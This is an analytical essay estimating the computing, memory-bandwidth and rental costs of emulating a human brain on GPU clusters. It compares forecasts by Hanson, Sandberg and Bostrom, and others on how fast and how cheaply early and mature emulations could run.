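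Zanichelli and colleagues compared these requirements with existing machines. Google had shown a cluster of 50,944 of its own AI chips with a peak speed of 10^19 16-bit operations per second. Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, had 100,000 H100s and a theoretical peak of about 10^20. The researchers concluded that one modern graphics processor could hold a worm's or a fly's brain, that a mouse brain would need a small cluster, and that a human brain in the more complex scenario would need something approaching Colossus.

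Schons, who led the project, estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 10^19 operations per second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of data. That much data would fill the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, and Schons gives a round figure of 20,000 graphics processors.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an event-driven program would cut the total arithmetic by several orders of magnitude. They expect this even in the complex scenario, where neurons still need updating at every step, because synapses account for most of the arithmetic. They conclude that real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible "in the not-too-distant future", though probably only on large clusters at first.

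This conclusion applies to something less than an emulated person. Both scenarios leave out long-term learning, so the emulation could not form new memories. They also leave out neuromodulators and glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Neither scenario would qualify as a viable emulation under Schons's list of necessary components. A model could also be more detailed than the complex scenario. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, which would raise the requirements in proportion.

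The estimates also count operations and bytes without showing that a cluster could get the data to its processors in time. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that their memory estimates assume the interconnect is not the bottleneck, and that this may not hold in practice. Schons goes further and says that a simulation on 20,000 processors would still be slowed because the processors would spend most of their time moving data, but does not say by how much.

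### What 20,000 processors could do

The bounds from earlier sections can supply the missing number. At eight bytes per synapse, a brain with 86 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses would exactly fill the memory of 20,000 H100s. Learning requires extra data, such as a record of recent spikes at each synapse, and doubling the storage to 16 bytes per synapse would raise the total to 40,000. Without learning, at eight bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would need 10,000 H100s and 1,000 trillion would need 100,000.

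Memory bandwidth makes a fully time-driven program on 20,000 H100s run about 240 times slower than life. Reaching real time by adding hardware would take nearly five million H100s. Arithmetic is a much looser limit. The 20,000 chips have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, twice Schons's requirement, but an H100 reaches its peak only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, as AI models do. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, each chip manages about 67 trillion operations per second, which would make the emulation about seven times slower than life.

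An event-driven program does much better. Suppose neurons fire once a second on average, and delivering a spike to one synapse takes 100 operations and moves 192 bytes. Suppose also that each neuron takes four million operations per second, the upper figure Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse neuron, and that each neuron update reads and rewrites 80 bytes, enough for four variables in each of five compartments. For each part of the machine, the table shows how fast the emulation could run if that part were the only limit.

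| Limit on 20,000 H100s | Smallest slowdown factor |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 32-bit | 0.27 |
| Memory bandwidth, neurons reread at every 0.1 ms step | 2.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, neurons reread once per ten steps | 0.8 |
| Latency, doubling method, 0.1 ms minimum delay | 0.27 |
| Latency, doubling method, 1 ms minimum delay | 0.03 |
| Network bandwidth, random wiring, 25 gigabytes/s per processor | 4.5 |
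| Network bandwidth, random wiring, 200 gigabytes/s per processor | 0.6 |

Someone who considered only arithmetic and latency would predict that early emulations run faster than humans. If each processor computes first and then exchanges spikes, these two limits together allow about twice human speed with a minimum delay of 0.1 milliseconds, and about 3.4 times with a minimum delay of one millisecond. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, would raise the 3.4 to about six. "Up to five times human speed" is therefore a fair summary of what arithmetic and latency allow.

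Memory bandwidth brings the estimate back to roughly real time. Event-driven software removes the factor of 240 by not reading idle synapses. Bandwidth still limits the speed, though, because spikes reach scattered memory addresses and the neurons still need updating. The best case in the table is only about 1.3 times faster than real time, and it relies on advancing each neuron ten steps at a time, which is possible only if no spike can arrive sooner. If neurons fired twice a second, the emulation would run about 1.4 times slower than real time.

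If a project bought four times as many H100s and left three quarters of their memory empty, bandwidth would allow the emulation to run at about five times biological speed. But if some spikes had to arrive within 0.1 milliseconds, latency would limit it to about three times biological speed.

The network is the most uncertain part. At a workshop described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Michael Andregg of Fathom Radiant argued that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication. He put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. If the wiring were random, each of the 20,000 processors would need about 900 gigabits per second to receive its spikes in real time, and at that price the network alone would cost about $180 million. Real brains have many short connections, so placing neighbouring neurons on the same processor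 would reduce the traffic considerably.

Only nearly perfect software would reach these limits. The doubling method would exchange spikes among 20,000 processors in about 27 microseconds. The Digital Twin Brain spent about 50 milliseconds of each step on overhead that did not depend on the number of spikes. That is nearly 2,000 times as long, although the overhead included more than the exchange. Schons attributes the simulation's slowness mainly to communication between processors. The simulation ran more than 12 times slower than its memory bandwidth would have allowed an event-driven program to run. An emulation on 20,000 H100s that fell short of its best bandwidth limit by the same factor would run about ten times slower than a biological brain.

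The calculation is therefore consistent with the cautious claim that real time may be feasible on a large cluster, but only if the emulated brain has few compartments, low firing rates and synapses that are updated only when a spike arrives. It rules out five times human speed, at least on a machine whose memory is full.

### The argument for very fast minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson puts the typical emulation at about a thousand times human speed and suggests that the fastest could reach about a million. The argument starts from the speed of circuits. If a circuit can work out whether a neuron fires in a modest number of cycles, and each cycle is far shorter than the neuron's own response, then a computer with enough circuits could run a mind enormously faster than a brain:

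speedup = neuron's response time ÷ (cycles needed × length of one cycle)

Suppose a neuron takes ten milliseconds to respond, and the circuit emulating it has a cycle of one nanosecond. If the circuit needs 10,000 cycles to compute the response, the emulation could run 1,000 times faster than a biological brain. If it needs only ten cycles, it could run a million times faster.

The formula has no term for the number of neurons, because a brain's neurons all work at once and enough circuits could simulate them all at once. In the calculation above, each H100 has to simulate 4.3 million neurons, and at any moment most of them would be waiting to be updated. Hanson's argument therefore depends on having far more hardware per neuron than a project that could barely afford to store the brain would have.

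It also assumes that the data is already at the circuit. A program that read each synapse only once per biological second would need 1,000 passes through memory a second to run 1,000 times faster than life, and an H100 can make only 42. For a millionfold speedup, one access to ordinary DRAM would take ten times as long as the circuit is allowed in the example. The synapses would have to be stored in on-chip memory or, as in a brain, be part of the circuit that uses them. Intel's Loihi 2 chips have nearly enough bandwidth for a millionfold speedup, but emulating a human brain would take about 500 million of them, and spikes would have to travel between chips. With a minimum biological delay of one millisecond, even a thousandfold speedup leaves only a microsecond for each exchange, which is about how long one message takes on LineShine.

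Small systems, such as a BrainScaleS wafer, can achieve large speedups. This supports Hanson's point about circuits, but is little evidence of how fast a brain spread over millions of wafers would run.

Hanson was describing an established industry rather than the first emulations. According to the Foresight Institute, his talk at the 2023 workshop, "What If Cheap Emulations?", assumed that emulations are affordable and predicted an economy in which most of them are copies of the most productive people, run much faster than humans and work for subsistence wages. Manufacturers there would have good reason to design hardware for emulated brains, whereas the first research team to run an emulation might have to use whatever AI chips it could rent. Hanson can therefore be right about mature emulations even if the first ones are slow. He also expects some emulations to run far slower than people,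 because slow minds are cheaper.

### The case for minds slowed by memory

Among these writers, Schons comes closest to predicting that memory would make early emulations slow. The essay identifies reading and writing data as the main computational bottleneck but doesn't predict a speed. That view can support a much stronger conclusion when combined with the bandwidth bound.

If the first successful emulation includes more detail than it needs, for the reason Sandberg and Bostrom gave, some of that detail will probably involve voltage or calcium at the synapse. These change continuously and affect learning, so the program would have to update synapses even between spikes. If the team also runs the emulation on the first computer with enough memory, as builders of large simulations often have, it would run 240 times slower than real time on H100s, and faster arithmetic would not speed it up.

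The slowdown might get worse over time. Schons optimistically estimates that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s. If memory capacity kept outgrowing bandwidth at the rates Gholami and colleagues reported, then after 20 years a machine with full memory could read all of it only four or five times a second, and the same emulation would run more than 2,000 times slower than real time. It would also be much cheaper, because each processor would hold much more of the brain.

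The weakest part of this case is the forecast that pass rates will fall. The pass rate rose between the first Earth Simulator and El Capitan, largely because designers adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI companies also need bandwidth badly and can pay for it.

It is also doubtful that the emulation would fill the machine's memory. In Sandberg's model, scanning or neuroscience arrived after the hardware in 43% of the successful futures, and in those cases the team would probably have memory to spare. Spreading the brain over ten times as many processors would cut the bandwidth slowdown from a factor of 240 to 24. A team that also advanced each neuron and its synapses ten steps at a time could get close to real time, although communication between processors would be a serious problem at that speed.

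The assumption about detail is harder to dismiss, since nobody knows whether an emulation can safely skip updating synapses between spikes. But extra detail does not always make memory bandwidth the tighter limit. Sandberg and Bostrom's compartment model would fill the memory of 125,000 H100s. By the total in their table, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would make it run about 1,200 times slower than real time, while memory bandwidth would slow it by a factor of only 240. If each compartment needs a tenth as many operations, as their text implies, arithmetic would slow it by a factor of about 120, and memory bandwidth would be the tighter limit. This tenfold uncertainty determines which limit applies, but an early emulation with that much detail would be slow either way.

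The predictions compare as follows.

| Author | Date | Predicted speed | Assumed bottleneck | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Close to real time, even for early emulations | Processing power | Between a spiking network and the cell's metabolism |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Real time by assumption; possibly much faster if scanning or neuroscience comes last | Processing power | Random, centred on detailed electrophysiology |
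| Hanson | 2016 | Typically about 1,000 times human speed, and up to about a million, for mature emulations | Circuit cycles per neuron firing | Whatever detail proves necessary |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 2025 | Real time may be feasible on large clusters | Memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth | Point neurons or five compartments, without long-term learning |
| Schons | 2026 | Slowed by data movement; no figure given | Reading and writing data | Simplest neuron models |
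| Calculation for 20,000 H100s | – | At best 1.3 times human speed; about ten times slower with software like the Digital Twin Brain's | Memory bandwidth and communication | Five compartments, event-driven synapses, without long-term learning |

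## What does the ratio do to the price of a fast or a slow mind?

The slow minds that Hanson expects would be cheaper only up to a point, because someone has to pay for an emulation's memory however slowly it runs. How much slowing down saves depends on the relative price of memory and computing.

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explained Hanson's reasoning with two imaginary emulations. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, so her computing costs about twice as much. Her memory costs the same as his, because thinking faster does not make a mind any bigger. As a formula:

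cost per hour = (computing price × speed) + memory price

Speed here is a fraction of human speed. The computing price is the hourly cost of the processing for a mind at human speed, and the memory price is the hourly cost of storing that mind. The two parts of the bill are equal at:

break-even speed = memory price ÷ computing price

Far above the break-even speed, halving an emulation's speed nearly halves its cost. At the break-even speed, halving it saves a quarter, and at a tenth of the break-even speed, less than 5%. Hanson calls the break-even speed the "base" speed in *The Ghosts Of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, and thinks it is close to the slowest speed that makes economic sense.

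### Hanson's slowest minds

In 2015 Hanson put the base speed between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. At the middle estimate, an emulation running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced little more than a year. Hanson imagined retired and unlucky emulations slowing towards such speeds, and compared them to ghosts.

The estimate uses the price of disk storage. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* assumed that a brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes and that disks cost $30 per terabyte and last five years, so storage would cost between 0.7 and 7 cents an hour. A few months earlier, Grace had estimated the price of computing at three of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail, at about $100,000 an hour for a spiking network, $1 billion for a compartment model and $1 trillion for a model of the cell's metabolism. Neither Grace nor Hanson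 shows the division, but 7 cents divided by the first two prices gives roughly 10^-6 and 10^-10, and 0.7 cents divided by the third gives roughly 10^-14. If that is how they got the range, nearly all of its width comes from not knowing how much detail an emulation needs.

The division also uses the same 10 to 100 terabytes at every level of detail, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's own storage figures for the three levels are 8,000, 10,000 and a million terabytes. At 2015 prices, their figures give base speeds of about 5 × 10^-5, 7 × 10^-9 and 7 × 10^-10, so the slowest minds would be much faster than Hanson thought. Pricing the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic also raises the result. On that basis, AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* put storage at between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth of the cost of computing.

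Disks can be fast enough for very slow emulations. At 10^-10 of human speed, a simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds takes eleven and a half days, and the disk store planned for LineShine could read everything it holds in 18 hours. At a millionth of human speed, each step takes only 100 seconds, which is far too short to read the whole emulation from disk.

### The same calculation in late 2026

The emulation in the previous section takes up 1,600 terabytes and fills 20,000 H100s. It would fill 10,000 with fewer synapses, or 40,000 with learning. At $2 an hour per chip, running it costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

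An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in January, and rents have risen about 35% since then, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the range becomes $27,000 to $110,000 an hour, and the central case of 20,000 chips costs $54,800.

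The break-even speed depends on where the emulation is kept.

| Where the emulation is kept | Cost of keeping it there, per hour | Break-even speed |
|---|---|---|
| HBM of 20,000 H100s | $54,800, including the processors | Slowing down saves nothing |
| Rented DRAM | $6,700 | About 1/8 of human speed |
| Hard disks | $1.80 | About 1/30,000 of human speed |

An emulation that stays in HBM occupies all 20,000 chips however slowly it runs, so its owner pays the same rent per hour at any speed. Little of that rent pays for the memory itself. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. At that price, 1,600 terabytes would cost $38 million to $70 million, or $900 to $1,600 an hour over five years. The rest of the rent covers processors, servers, electricity and profit,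 and nobody can rent the HBM without paying for these too.

To save money, the owner has to move the emulation to cheaper memory between runs and let other customers use the processors. The emulation can then run at full speed in short bursts, so its average speed is low. The DRAM price in the table, $0.0045 per gigabyte-hour, is what the cloud company Nebius charges for memory on its ordinary servers, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Refilling an H100's memory from DRAM takes about three seconds over links of 25 gigabytes per second. An emulation could therefore run for ten minutes, wait in DRAM for an hour or so, and lose only about 1% of its processor time to the moves.

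Disks are much cheaper but much more awkward to use. Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* lists a 4-terabyte drive at about $240 and an 8-terabyte drive at $400, or $50 to $60 per terabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* implies about $40 per terabyte for the large drives that data centres buy. At $50 per terabyte, the emulation's disks cost $80,000, or $1.80 an hour over five years, excluding electricity and spare copies.

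If the program went back to disk for every step, one biological second would take about 20 years on a store as slow as LineShine's. That is far below the break-even speed, so this emulation also has to run in bursts. It could load in 160 seconds if it were spread across all of LineShine's store, but the 20,000 processors would sit idle while it loaded. Loading and saving would cost nearly $5,000 each time, so the bursts need to be long. At the break-even speed, an emulated person might wake for one hour every three and a half years, at an average cost of about $32,000 a year. Hanson anticipated this kind of cost in *Fast Em Bosses* on Overcoming Bias, where he warned that swapping an emulation between different kinds of hardware could be expensive.

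The new disk figure is more than 300,000 times Hanson's middle estimate. Most of the difference comes from the lower cost of computing, because the event-driven emulation costs $54,800 an hour to run rather than $1 billion. It also needs 16 times the maximum storage that AI Impacts allowed. Higher disk prices account for less than a factor of two.

### What the memory shortage changes

Hanson meant his estimate to hold for decades, assuming that computing and memory would keep getting cheaper at similar rates. But AI Impacts had already found in 2015 that computing was getting ten times cheaper about every four years, while disk prices had hardly moved since 2011. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the ratio between processing and memory had not been constant in real machines. Another commenter replied that there would still be a base speed if the ratio changed, though it would be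 harder to predict, and that the base speed rises whenever processing prices fall faster than memory prices.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Enough chips to hold the emulation would have cost $7 million at the October price and $38 million at the September price. H100 rents rose far less, so the break-even speed for someone who buys their own DRAM went up about fourfold. Measured against the H200, whose rent rose 160%, it only doubled.

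Customers who rent have been less affected by this so far. On 1 October Nebius raised its memory price by 41% and its H100 price by 17%. At Nebius's prices, the break-even speed rose from about a sixteenth of human speed to a thirteenth.

Memory prices look likely to rise further. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that DRAM contract prices will rise another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. Forecasts for 2027 by the market researcher TrendForce, as reported by EconoTimes, compound to a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts DRAM and flash at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If an emulation's hardware costs were divided as in the 2027 figure, an owner who kept the memory and gave up everything else would save only about a third.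 The comparison is loose because cloud companies buy a lot of storage that an emulation would not need.

### Why thinking faster can cost less

An employer would care less about the cost per hour than about the cost per subjective hour, meaning an hour of the emulated person's own experience. Dividing the cost equation by speed gives:

cost per subjective hour = computing price + (memory price ÷ speed)

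The second term shrinks as the emulation speeds up, so expensive memory is a reason to run fast. The effect is very large for an emulation stored in HBM, because the whole rent behaves like a memory price. The table uses the October rent of $2.74. The last two rows account for exchanging spikes every millisecond by the efficient doubling method, but not for the network's limited bandwidth.

| Machine and program | Speed (human = 1) | Cost per subjective hour |
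|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s, every synapse updated every 0.1 ms | 1/240 | $13 million |
| 20,000 H100s, software like the Digital Twin Brain's | 1/10 | $550,000 |
| 20,000 H100s, event-driven, at the bandwidth limit | 1.3 | $43,000 |
| 200,000 H100s, a tenth full | 9 | $60,000 |
| 2 million H100s, a hundredth full | 22 | $250,000 |

A mind is cheapest per subjective hour at about the speed that keeps the full machine's memory bandwidth in constant use. At lower speeds, the owner pays for unused bandwidth. Higher speeds require more machines, though at first the cost per subjective hour rises only slightly. At still higher speeds, latency becomes the main limit, and most of the extra hardware spends its time waiting for messages.

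*Fast Em Bosses* describes a curve of the same shape, with a premium for very slow minds, a long middle stretch where thinking twice as fast costs twice as much, and a rising premium at the top. But Hanson thinks the middle stretch is much longer, covering a factor of at least a trillion in speed, up to about a million times human speed. On H100s it ends at around ten times human speed. Even with the emulation kept on disk, it covers a factor of only about 300,000.

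Newer chips would not obviously lower the cost. In late November an Nvidia B300 cost $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so about 5,600 of them could store the emulation for $60,000 an hour. But each B300 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so its pass rate is lower than the H100's. The emulation would run at 0.85 of human speed and cost about $71,000 per subjective hour.

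At any of these prices, an emulated person would be a very expensive worker. In 2015, Grace assumed a human costs $100 an hour and expected 10^18 operations per second to fall to that price by about 2027. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, that much computing takes about 15,000 H100s and costs about $41,000 an hour.

### Could copies share the memory?

Hanson's equation includes the cost of separate memory for each mind. Copies of the same person start with identical synapses, so in principle they could share one stored set, and the processor could read each synapse once and use it for every copy.

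Companies that run language models already process many users' requests together. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters, spread over 20 H100s. Producing one piece of text for one user takes about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic but 27 milliseconds of reading parameters, so the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.2% of the time. If the chips process 100 users' requests together, they read each parameter once and use it 100 times, and the circuits could be busy up to about 20% of the time. The gain tapers off when reading each user's own data starts to take as long as reading the parameters.

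*Brain Efficiency* applies the same idea to brains. It estimates that a 2021 graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized neural network at the brain's own speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 processors, which could then run 1,000 copies at once. The essay concludes that a huge memory with a slow clock is better than a small memory with a fast one. On this view, a machine large enough to hold one mind should run many copies at moderate speed rather than one copy very fast.

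The argument works for a network that uses all its parameters at every step, which an event-driven emulation does not do. If neurons fire once a second, only one in a thousand fires in any given millisecond, so two copies living different lives will seldom need the same synapses at once. Sharing synapse reads among ten copies would save less than 1% of them. Sharing among a thousand would save 37%, but each copy would run hundreds of times slower than a person. Language models that use only some of their parameters at a time have a milder form of this problem. A comment under *Memory bandwidth constraints* quotes a report that OpenAI handled over 4,000 requests together, but each part of its model received only about 500.

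A fully time-driven program reads everything at every step. If its synapses never changed, 16 copies could share each pass through memory before an H100 reached its limit for 32-bit arithmetic, assuming ten operations per synapse. Each copy would still run 240 times slower than a biological brain, so a subjective hour would cost about $820,000, nearly 20 times as much as with an event-driven program. In a realistic model, idle synapses need updating because they change, and they change differently in each copy, so the copies could not share a pass.

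Copies could more usefully take turns on the same hardware. Software like the Digital Twin Brain's would leave 20,000 H100s waiting most of the time, so ten copies could share them, some computing while others waited for spikes. If the copies don't learn, each extra one needs little more than its own neuron states, about 7 terabytes on top of the 1,600 they share. Each copy would run at a tenth of human speed, but together they might do as much thinking as one person, cutting the cost per subjective hour from $550,000 to about $55,000.

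At the fast end, several minds can do more thinking than one on the same hardware, even without sharing. Two million H100s can run one mind at 22 times human speed, or 100 separate minds at 1.3 times human speed each, which together do about six times as much thinking. A buyer would choose the single fast mind only for work that is hard to divide. Hanson's examples are writing large, intricate software and managing a big organisation.

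### How soon learning separates the copies

Once copies learn, their synapses diverge. A program could keep one shared set and give a copy its own version of a synapse only when that synapse changes, but almost all of them would soon change. Suppose a synapse changes whenever both its neurons fire within 20 milliseconds of each other, and neurons fire independently once a second. Half of all synapses would then have changed after 17 seconds, and 99% within two minutes. At 0.1 spikes per second, the bottom of AI Impacts' range, half would have changed after about half an hour.

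The program could save some space by listing only the synapses that differ. Each entry needs about six bytes to identify the synapse and four for its new state. Storing every synapse in the copy, at four bytes each, takes less space once 40% of them have changed, which happens after 13 seconds at one spike per second.

The copies could still share the wiring, since connections form and disappear much more slowly than their strengths change. The wiring takes up half of each eight-byte entry, so ten learning copies would need 110,000 H100s, compared with 200,000 for ten unrelated people and little more than 20,000 for ten copies that cannot learn. But sharing the wiring would not make a subjective hour cheaper on a machine already at its bandwidth limit. Each copy's share would be only 11,000 chips, so it would run at about 0.7 of human speed and still cost about $43,000 per subjective hour.

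An owner could switch learning off and discard each copy after a short task, but such copies would suit only jobs that a person could do without remembering much of what had just happened. It would be better to store only the changes that matter. By Landauer's estimate of two bits per second, an hour of human learning comes to less than a kilobyte. Nobody knows how to pick out that kilobyte from trillions of altered synapses, but if somebody found a way, thousands of copies could share one memory for years.
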